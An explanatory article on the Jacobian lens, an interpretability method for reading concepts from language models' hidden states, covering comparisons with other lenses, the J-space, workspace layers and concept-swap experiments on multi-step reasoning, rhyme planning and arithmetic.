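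Yan and colleagues got a larger gain on Qwen3-8B by discarding most of the Jacobians. They measured how strongly each position affected each later one and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the recovery score from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5. Many of the weak pairs apparently add noise, but the useful signal is spread across more than a handful of positions.

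The J++-lens, a later refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, also changes how the Jacobians are weighted. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each one. It then combines the eight averages with weights that make known intermediate concepts easiest to read, and it uses a modified backward pass to reduce noise. The result is still one matrix per layer. However, fitting it requires questions with labelled intermediate concepts, whereas the original lens needs only ordinary text.

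### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to compare the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens. The prompts covered facts that take two steps to retrieve, word associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. In each prompt, the model had to compute a known one-word concept that was not in the input and was not the predicted output. The researchers chose one position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens there at any layer. They combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

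The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. On those two sets, the token after the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so the tuned lens, which predicts the next token, was unlikely to show anything else.

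Counting a concept as recovered if a lens finds it in any layer probably understates what the Jacobian lens adds. Nanda points out that an intermediate concept is likely still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. The logit lens therefore gets credit for finding the concept in a single late layer, even if it missed it in all the earlier ones.

To test whether the lens vectors also have effects inside the model, the researchers ablated the vector for the intermediate concept and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. On two-step facts, the change in KL divergence was about twice as large for the Jacobian lens vector as for the vector from either of the other lenses. Some advantage is expected, because the Jacobian lens builds its vectors from effects on the output. A large change could also mean that the ablation disrupted something other than the concept.

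A coordinate swap is harder to pass by accident, since the model has to give one particular new answer. If $V$ is the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for, say, "spider" and "ant", the swap is

$$h \;\to\; h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The vector $c$ holds the amounts of the two lens vectors in the hidden state, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The pseudoinverse of $V$, written $V^{+}$, gives the correct amounts even when the lens vectors aren't perpendicular. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. In Claude models of three sizes, swaps with Jacobian lens vectors produced the answer that fitted the new concept substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses' vectors.

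The order reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens does best and the Jacobian lens does worst, with readings further from Sonnet 4.5's final probabilities than even the logit lens's through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, which is reasonable given the other tests, but a different lens is better for finding out when a model settles on its answer.

The advantage of the Jacobian lens also depends on the layer. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the lenses gives a meaningful readout. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens vectors become closer in direction to the logit lens vectors for the same tokens, but the two lenses still rarely agree on the top token. This is where the Jacobian lens most often shows concepts that the logit lens misses. On a mental arithmetic prompt, for example, only the Jacobian lens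 shows "arithmetic" and "math" before both lenses show "nine" and then "seven". From about 62% to 92%, the logit lens increasingly shows the same concepts as the Jacobian lens. Anthropic calls the layers from 38% to 92% the workspace layers. In the last few layers, little computation remains for $J_\ell$ to summarise, and all the lenses show the next token.

### Why slopes can work better than a fitted forecast

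Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens "skips ahead" to the output. On their prompt with the amino acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens shows the next letter of the sequence, while the Jacobian lens shows a series of intermediate concepts. The tuned lens seems to predict from early signals what kind of token will come next, and then lists the most likely tokens of that kind.

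Nanda explains why a Jacobian should be less prone to the problem than a linear regression from a middle hidden state to the last one. The regression also learns the model's usual associations. The Jacobian measures what would happen if, for example, a "basketball" signal in the model were very slightly stronger. This change is too small to trigger the further processing that a strong signal would, so mostly the concept itself reaches the output.

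For example, suppose the later layers copy the amount of "spider" into the last hidden state and add 2 units of "eight" whenever that amount is above 1. Suppose also that the amount of "spider" is 0 in half of all texts and 2 in the other half. Then "eight" rises from 0 to 2 as "spider" does, so a regression gives a slope of 1 and translates each unit of "spider" as a unit of "spider" plus a unit of "eight". A tiny change to an amount of 0 or 2 never crosses the threshold of 1, so the Jacobian gives a slope of 0 for "eight" and translates "spider" as "spider" alone.

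The example depends on the later layers adding "eight" in an all-or-nothing step. If they added it in proportion to "spider", the Jacobian would also include "eight", and only averaging over texts that use "spider" in other ways would dilute it.

It also depends on how the amounts are distributed. Yan and colleagues point to a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein, which implies that if hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly equal to the regression slope:

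$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ is the function that the remaining layers compute. In the example, suppose the amount of "spider" follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the step at 1 is very steep but smooth. Both methods then give "eight" a slope of about 0.80. A few texts now fall at the threshold, where a tiny change has a very large effect, so the average again reflects the association.

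Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If they are right, Nanda's distinction still holds. Yan and colleagues allow for non-Gaussian states and measured the resulting gap on Qwen3-8B, where it shrank from the early layers towards the output. They treat the gap as an error in the Jacobian lens and use it to explain why the lens fails in early layers. On Nanda's account, some of this gap keeps "eight" out of the readout.

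Anthropic's comparison can't show how much of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from using slopes instead of regression, because the two lenses it tested also differ in the positions they cover. The tuned lens learns to match the output at one position, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later ones. A regression fitted to those same later positions would remove this difference.

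## How many concepts are dominant at once?

A Jacobian lens readout always has a top ten, even if the hidden state contains only one concept that a token can name. Several of the ten may be versions of the same word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore estimated the number of concepts by also measuring how many lens vectors it takes to rebuild a hidden state. Their counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 range from about 25 lens vectors down to one or two unrelated words, depending on what they counted.

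### Ranking tokens and rebuilding the state

Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider", (0.8, 0, 0.6) for "spiders" and (0, 1, 0) for "legs". For the hidden state $h = (3, 2, 0)$, the dot products are 3, 2.4 and 2. The two highest-ranked tokens are "spider" and "spiders", but "spiders" ranks above "legs" only because its lens vector resembles the one for "spider".

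The alternative is to look for a short sum of lens vectors that comes close to $h$. The best single choice is 3 times "spider", which leaves (0, 2, 0) unexplained. The dot product of "spiders" with this remainder is 0, while that of "legs" is 2. Adding 2 times "legs" completes the sum:

$$h = 3\,v_{\text{spider}} + 2\,v_{\text{legs}}$$

This method reports two tokens, "spider" and "legs". It can still report near-synonyms. If the third number of $h$ were 0.5 instead of 0, it would report "spiders" as a third, weaker entry.

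Trying every possible set of 25 tokens would take far too long, so Gurnee and colleagues use an approximate method called gradient pursuit. At each step, it adds the lens vector that best matches what is still unexplained and readjusts the weights. They don't allow negative weights, because the sum could then include "spiders" minus 0.8 times "spider", which is (0, 0, 0.6), a direction that corresponds to neither word.

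*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods on the same directions. It rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few lens vectors, and it also ranks all the tokens and reports both ends of the list. The bottom of the list shows the words that a direction makes the model less likely to say, which the sum can't show.

### Why the J-space isn't an ordinary subspace

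The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. If $v_i$ is the lens vector for token $i$, and the sum may use up to $k$ tokens, the J-space is

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| = k,\; c_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

where $S$ can be any set of $k$ tokens. The limit $k$ is essential. A model has more lens vectors than dimensions, and together they usually span the whole residual stream. Without the limit, and with weights of either sign, every hidden state would belong to the J-space.

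With $k = 1$, the toy J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one along each lens vector. It contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) but not their sum, (1, 1, 0), or the negative of the first, (−1, 0, 0). An ordinary subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. With $k = 2$, the toy J-space consists of three flat wedges, one for each pair of tokens. In general, it is a union of $k$-dimensional cones.

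Most hidden states lie outside the J-space, but each has a nearest point in it, called its J-space component. For $h = (3, 2, 0)$ and $k = 1$, the component is $(3, 0, 0)$, which accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the squared length of $h$. With $k = 2$, the component is $h$ itself. The share of a hidden state that lies in the J-space therefore depends on $k$. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary and vary it between analyses, usually keeping it at 25 or below.

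### About 25 lens vectors and a tenth of the variance

The researchers got the figure of 25 by rebuilding hidden states from Sonnet 4.5 with more and more lens vectors. They did the same with an equally large set of random directions, because a set with tens of thousands of directions will always contain some that happen to fit. They stopped counting when the next lens vector improved the fit by less than the next random direction did. The count was close to zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of around 25 in the workspace layers, though it varies with the text.

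*J-Space* then measured how much more of the variance in the hidden states these lens vectors explained than the random directions did. The difference was never more than 10% of the variance in the five workspace layers tested. As the paper points out, this doesn't mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

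A direction can explain little of the variance and still determine the output. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 10 or −10, equally often, and has no effect on the later layers. Another is 1 or −1, also equally often, and the answer depends on it. The variances are 100 and 1, so the number that affects the answer accounts for only about 1% of the total. A Jacobian would pick out this second number, because it measures the effect of a change on the later layers, regardless of how much the number usually varies. Ostrow and colleagues proved more generally that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little of the variance or arbitrarily much.

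This shows only that a small share could matter. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, with $k = 16$, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

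Next, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped the chosen item for another, using either the J-space components or the remainders, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. Swapping the lens vectors themselves did so in 88%. The lens's construction favours the J-space components here too, but the gap is very large for a component with so little of the variance.

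### What lies outside the J-space

Sparse autoencoders give some idea of what the rest of the hidden state contains, since their features don't have to correspond to tokens. To decide whether a feature lies in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues take the dot product of its direction with every lens vector. They then calculate how sharply the resulting scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ stand out, using a statistic called excess kurtosis:

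$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_t-\bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Here $n$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\bar{s}$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, $\kappa$ is about zero. $\kappa$ is large when a few tokens score far above the rest, which means the feature points along only a few lens vectors.

One feature with a $\kappa$ of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features, responds to numerical constraints. Its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to output "limit". A feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation has a $\kappa$ of only 0.5, and one for the loop variable in a countdown loop has 0.3. Their top tokens are unrelated to what they respond to. Most features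 also have a low $\kappa$, and many of them track syntax or similar low-level details of the text.

Features that trigger the next word also have a high $\kappa$, so a high $\kappa$ alone doesn't make a feature part of the workspace. The researchers excluded a feature if, where it was most active, the actual next token was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. The share of features that remained in the J-space began to rise around the start of the workspace layers and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. This figure depends on both cutoffs and on how the autoencoder divides up the hidden state, since one feature can combine something that belongs in the J-space with something that doesn't.

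### How many words from a list are present

The model may use several lens vectors for one idea, so 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words, separated by commas, and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present in the readout at any comma. The number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out. In a single layer, 79% of the way through the model, only one or two were present. The researchers conclude that the model increases its capacity by holding different concepts in different layers. After a word drops out, attention can still retrieve information from the position where the model read it.

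Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items, it contained nearly all 80 words on the list, including those the model hadn't read yet. Because 80 words can't fit in one layer's top 25, this count depends on combining layers. It also depends on ranking, which favours words with similar lens vectors. If the hidden state contains a strong component that all the animal words share, they all move up the ranking together. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the model represents the category "animal" through many of its members, rather than remembering 80 separate items.

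A new category quickly displaces the old one in the readout. When eight animals were followed by colours, colour words took over after a single colour, and most of the animals disappeared. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the change of category seems to clear them, not just the number of words that follow.

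The number of concepts that can be dominant at once also depends on what the model is doing. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both could appear at the same position. Where one was in the top ten, the other was there too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that compared readouts from separate prompts. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and calculate 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer mostly appeared at different positions. They appeared together in 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. The answer still reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task.

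### Three bands of layers

All these counts apply to the workspace layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues located this band partly by comparing the lens vectors of different layers. In each layer, they computed how similar every token's lens vector is to every other's, for example whether "spider" is closer to "insect" than to "Tuesday". They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to score how well these patterns match between two layers. The scores showed an early block covering about the first third of the layers, a long middle block and a short final one.

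Four further statistics change at roughly the same depths:

| Statistic | First third | Workspace layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the readout contains the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps sharply |
| Excess kurtosis of the readout's scores | Near zero | High | Falling |
| How long the top token persists across nearby positions | Near chance | Longest | Falling towards chance |
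| Share of dimensions over which the lens vectors spread | Small | Large | Somewhat larger |

The readouts are noisy in the early layers and reflect next-token predictions in the last few. In the layers between, they concentrate on a few tokens that persist from one position to the next, which suggests content that lasts beyond the current word. Some of this persistence may be due to the method, since Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens favours directions whose effects stay steady across positions.

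The start of the workspace could also be partly an artefact of the lens. Early layers are so far from the output that they may contain concepts in a form the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found, without using the lens, that the model begins to commit sharply to one reading of an ambiguous input at about the same depth. They describe the boundary at the end of the workspace as "somewhat post-hoc", and give no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from one that drives the next word.

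The Intrinsic Perspective essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* argues that the last layers fall outside the workspace only because the researchers chose to exclude readouts that mostly match the output. It also cites an outside analysis of open models in which the three sharp blocks don't appear, though it notes that this wasn't an exact replication. Anthropic reports that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

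Other independent results support a middle band, but not fixed boundaries. *an exploration of the j lens*, a blog post that uses the same CKA comparison, finds an early block, a middle block and a very short final one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) combines CKA with the four other kinds of statistic on five models, and places the middle band at different depths in different models. It treats kurtosis only as supporting evidence. In two Qwen models, the concentration of the scores fluctuated from layer to layer, so the paper had to use longer trends to set the boundaries.

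The amount of text used to fit the lens seems to matter less. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text, on between 1 and 1,000 prompts. A broad split between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the pattern was close to its final form with 100. Because this split has only two parts, it doesn't support the existence of a separate final band. The 38% and 92% figures are specific to Sonnet 4.5, so anyone applying the lens to another model has to find its middle band first.

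## Do the words read out take part in the model's reasoning?

A word can be among the few that dominate a hidden state without affecting the answer. Jacobian lens vectors reflect average effects over other texts, so a high rank for "spider" doesn't show whether the model used the concept to get from webs to the answer 8. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues replaced concepts inside the model and checked whether its answers changed to match.

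### Exchanging two concepts

Their main tool is the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in a hidden state. Suppose that hidden states have three numbers, and that the lens vectors are $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ for "spider" and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "ant". The hidden state $h = (3, 1, 2)$ then contains 2.25 units of "spider" and 1.25 units of "ant", which together make (3, 1, 0). With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, the swap is

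$$c = V^{+}h = (2.25,\ 1.25), \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big) = h - v_s + v_t = (2.6,\ 1.8,\ 2)$$

The third number stays at 2 because neither lens vector involves it. The dot products were 3 for "spider" and 2.6 for "ant" in the old state, and they are reversed in the new one. Using the dot products as the amounts of each vector to exchange wouldn't have worked, because the two vectors overlap and each dot product includes some of the other concept. "Spider" would have stayed slightly ahead, at 2.84 to 2.76.

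The researchers make the swap at every token position, usually over a range of layers. If they left one position unchanged, attention could bring the original concept back from there.

### Two-step questions

In the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 factual questions that each need a known intermediate concept. They picked each replacement concept at random from the same category, and counted a swap as successful if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the hidden state would rarely produce these answers.

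Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because the model may not use the concept, or the lens vector may just be a poor match for it. Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts. Removing an imperfect vector takes out only a fraction of the concept, and adding one also adds its error to the hidden state.

Gurnee and colleagues report that, before the Jacobian lens, researchers had already used the logit lens to find intermediate concepts and had changed models' answers by intervening along the directions they found. The newer *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested swaps on five other models, using concept representations designed to cover names longer than one token. Each prompt was paired with another that asked for the same relation but needed a different concept. Swapping in the other prompt's concept brought that prompt's answer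 into the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model.

The paper also tested the two halves of the swap separately. Adding the new concept without removing the old one promoted the new answer, but the old answer stayed in the top ten more often than after a full swap. Removing the old concept without adding the new one promoted the new answer in only 3.7 to 5.4% of trials. The new answer therefore depends on adding the new concept, not just on disrupting the old one.

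Changing a model's internal representation can change its answer without producing the intended one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* showed models a national flag and asked questions about the country's capital, such as its airport code. When the researchers changed the internal representation of Denmark to Jamaica, the answer changed from "CPH" to "SIN" instead of the intended "KIN". The model evidently used the country, but the later steps didn't run correctly on the replacement. In 40 such cases, changing both the country and the capital produced the intended answer more often than changing the country alone.

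### Does "France" already contain "Paris"?

Successful swaps may have a simpler explanation. If the lens vector for "France" overlaps with the one for "Paris", swapping "France" for "China" might also replace some "Paris" with "Beijing". The answer would then change even if the model never derived the capital from the country.

Nanda describes a more elaborate version, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might link champagne to a general direction for Frenchness and separately represent that the answer should be a capital. "Paris" could be the sum of these two, and "France" the sum of Frenchness and a direction for countries. The model would then reach "Paris" through two parallel steps, without France as an intermediate concept.

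Gurnee and colleagues tested for overlap between the intermediate concept and the answer by swapping one or the other over different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate worked only because it also introduced part of the new answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. So at some layers, replacing the intermediate "France" changed the model's answer, while replacing the answer "Paris" had much less effect.

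Nanda considers this good evidence against both versions. If "France" worked through its overlap with "Paris", swapping it should be a weaker form of swapping "Paris". If both worked through Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well. His conclusion applies only to Anthropic's results, since his own team found that swapping the answer worked better on Qwen 3.6 27B. The timing comparison also covers only successful swaps, and its gap is a median, so some prompts may have no gap. Overlap could still explain some of the 70%.

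Another way to separate the explanations is to choose a swap for which each predicts a different answer. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, developed such a test for small networks whose parts exchange messages. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers take the internal message from the second story, put it into the network while it processes the first, and ask where the football is:

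- "Room" means that the network ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message carried a finished answer from the second story.
- "Hospital" means that the message named Bill, and the receiving part looked up where Bill was in the first story.

Two of the networks differed only in their training data. They had the same accuracy and gave the same results under ablation and an ordinary swap, but this test showed that one passed on finished answers while the other combined the message with information in the receiving part.

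Swapping "spider" for "ant" can't make this distinction, because the expected answer is 6 in either case. One of Anthropic's arithmetic experiments can.

### Arithmetic with several steps

To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model could first get 21, then 42 and finally 49. Gurnee and colleagues swapped several of the concepts involved while Sonnet 4.5 answered this prompt, and each of the following swaps gave it a new first choice:

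| Swap | New answer | Calculation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

In the first two rows, swapping in the lens vector for 63 changed the answer from 49 to 70 or 133, depending on which number it replaced. If the vector had merely pushed the model to say 63, the answer would have been 63 both times. An overlap between the vector and a particular answer can't easily explain both results either. The later layers must have carried out different calculations on it. This is the clearest evidence that the model computes with the words in the readout, although it comes from a single arithmetic problem.

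The order in which the numbers appear also fits. On the same problem, none of the three appeared in Opus 4.5's readouts in roughly the first third of its layers. In the readouts at the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top first, about 71% of the way through the layers. 42 followed roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

The researchers checked this order without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts where the first result was 21, and over many where it was some other number. They added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state, one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer accordingly at around 71% of the model's depth, but not earlier or later. Changing 42 worked at around 79%, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

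Nanda finds the result particularly convincing because two methods point to the same layers. He adds that Anthropic sampled only some of the layers, so the division between the steps may be less sharp than it looks.

### Planned rhymes and choices of strategy

An intermediate concept can also be a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light," the line ended in "morning light."

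The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning than the change in the rhyme. Adding "light" to the hidden states could make the model output "light" at the end of the line without any planning. But "morning" comes before the rhyme and the researchers didn't add it, so the model must have chosen it to lead up to the new ending.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) had already reported similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit".

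In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, this intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have chosen the rhyme at the end of the line, or the researchers' tools may have failed to detect a plan.

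In another test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of its past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then reply with a single letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the "happy" version produced readouts such as "repeat" and "continuation", while the "sad" version produced "switch" and "change". When the researchers swapped these concepts between the versions, the reply changed from A to B in the "happy" version and from B to A in the "sad" version.

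The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was prominent in the readout, so the lens wasn't just reproducing the instructions. Overlap with the answer is also an unlikely explanation, because the lens vector for "repeat" comes from averages over ordinary text, where repeating something has no particular connection with the letter A. The model had to combine "repeat" with its last choice. Nanda says he has basically no good alternative explanation for this result.

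### One swap for many questions

If "France" is a concept that many parts of the model can use, the same swap should work for any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several prompts about France, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They made the same change to the model's internal states each time, replacing "France" with "China". The model gave China's capital, language and continent.

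The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question and four items, which allowed 12 swaps per question and 192 in all. The answer that fit the swapped-in item ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the new one often appeared further down its list of candidate answers. In many cases the swap apparently moved the hidden state in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling the swap's strength helped.

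Success could be predicted from how strongly the original concept was present before any intervention, as measured by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the concept's lens vector. Countries scored highest on this measure and number words lowest. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. The arithmetic experiment shows that the lens can capture some numbers, so neither explanation applies to all numbers.

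This test shows that several later calculations can use the same representation of a country. The evidence is much weaker for the other three categories. Unlike the two-step questions, this test names "France" in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model can infer a concept it hasn't read.

### Which part of a concept has the effect?

The swaps described so far used lens vectors or groups of features, so they don't show whether swapping the rest of a hidden state would have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this first on concepts that the model reports. In one example, a swap changed the sport that Sonnet 4.5 said it had thought of from "Soccer" to "Rugby". In tests of this kind, swapping the J-space components succeeded in 59% of trials, and swapping the rest succeeded in 5%.

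Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. A change outside it could lead later layers to work out the concept again and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer and position, the remainders had no effect on the answer.

The researchers found the same pattern for planted concepts such as "lightning". They had noticed by chance that "elephant" was the most likely next word when they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a planted thought. "Elephant" also ranked high in the readout at a comma earlier in the prompt. They suspected that the model was reporting what was in the J-space at that comma, so they tested this by adding other concepts. The J-space components of these concepts produced reports almost as often as the full lens vectors. The parts left after removing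 those components produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

Attention has to carry a planted concept from the prompt to the reply. The researchers picked out the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that passed on lens vectors most strongly and with the least change. When they switched these heads off, the model reported the planted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off as many randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate.

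The lens selects vectors for their effect on words, so it isn't very surprising that they affect what a model reports. Reasoning is a harder test. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built another representation of each intermediate concept. For China, for example, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component, made from 25 lens vectors, typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance of this representation.

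| What the researchers swapped | How often the answer changed to fit |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space component worked as well as the lens vectors, and more than twice as often as the much larger remainder. Some of this gap arises because the lens favours directions with large and consistent effects, as Ostrow and colleagues showed. The drop from 28% to 6% is more informative, because it suggests that the remainder changes the answer mainly by bringing the new concept into the J-space.

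In the last test, holding the J-space coordinates fixed also kept the original concept there. The low success rate could therefore mean that the J-space outweighed the remainder, not that the remainder has no effect by itself. But swapping the J-space component succeeded in 61% of trials, even though the remainder also still represented the original concept when the swap began. For this kind of question, the J-space appears to influence the answer more than the rest of the hidden state does, though the rest may have some influence too.

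### Tracing how the model computed a concept

Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and places the Jacobian lens mainly in the first group. In the arithmetic problem, for example, the lens finds 21 but not how the model added 4 and 17 to get it. Swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers in the J-space has almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do this first addition outside the J-space.

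Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, aim to show the calculation as well. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

1. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up for the differences between the imitation and the original. They took the attention patterns from the original model.
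3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the weak contributions. The result is a graph with features as nodes and their effects as links.
4. They labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related ones by hand.
5. They changed the features in the original model to test what the graph predicted.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, "capital" separately activates features that prepare the model to say a capital, and both groups contribute to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features instead, the features for saying a capital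 weakened and the "Texas" features changed little. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

The lens might show "Texas" on this prompt, but the graph also shows what led to "Texas", what represents the request for a capital, and where the two combine. The graph includes a shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step path. Swapping the intermediate concept could succeed without revealing the shortcut.

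To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". When the prompt contains a further step, as in (4 + 5) × 3, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. A readout containing "9" wouldn't distinguish between these two effects.

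An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, so it is a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it there. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say their published examples are successful cases and cover only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

The original method also can't explain why an attention head attends to one position instead of another, because it takes the attention patterns as given. In a circuit that finds the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing where attention heads attended, and the graph didn't show that step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too. Several groups have since built their own versions of the method. Hanna,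 Lewis and Ameisen describe one software library that supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

Gurnee and colleagues combined the two approaches by building an attribution graph with lens vectors as its nodes. The graph needs no transcoder, and every node already has a name. But most of the influence on the output passes through parts of the hidden states that the lens vectors don't capture, so the graph is much less complete than one based on a trained dictionary of features.

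In the graph for the arithmetic problem, 42 receives input from both 21 and "doubled", and the number 2 never appears as a node. The model seems to merge "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. The link from "doubled" to 42 is fairly weak, yet swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer. The graph was useful for choosing this experiment, but the strength of the link did not predict the result well.

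## Which computations run without the readable words?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to add 4 and 17 without using the lens vectors for either number, although it then relies on the vector for their sum. Gurnee and colleagues expected many other computations to bypass the lens vectors. To find some, they gave the model several tasks that use the same piece of information in different ways.

### One passage, several questions

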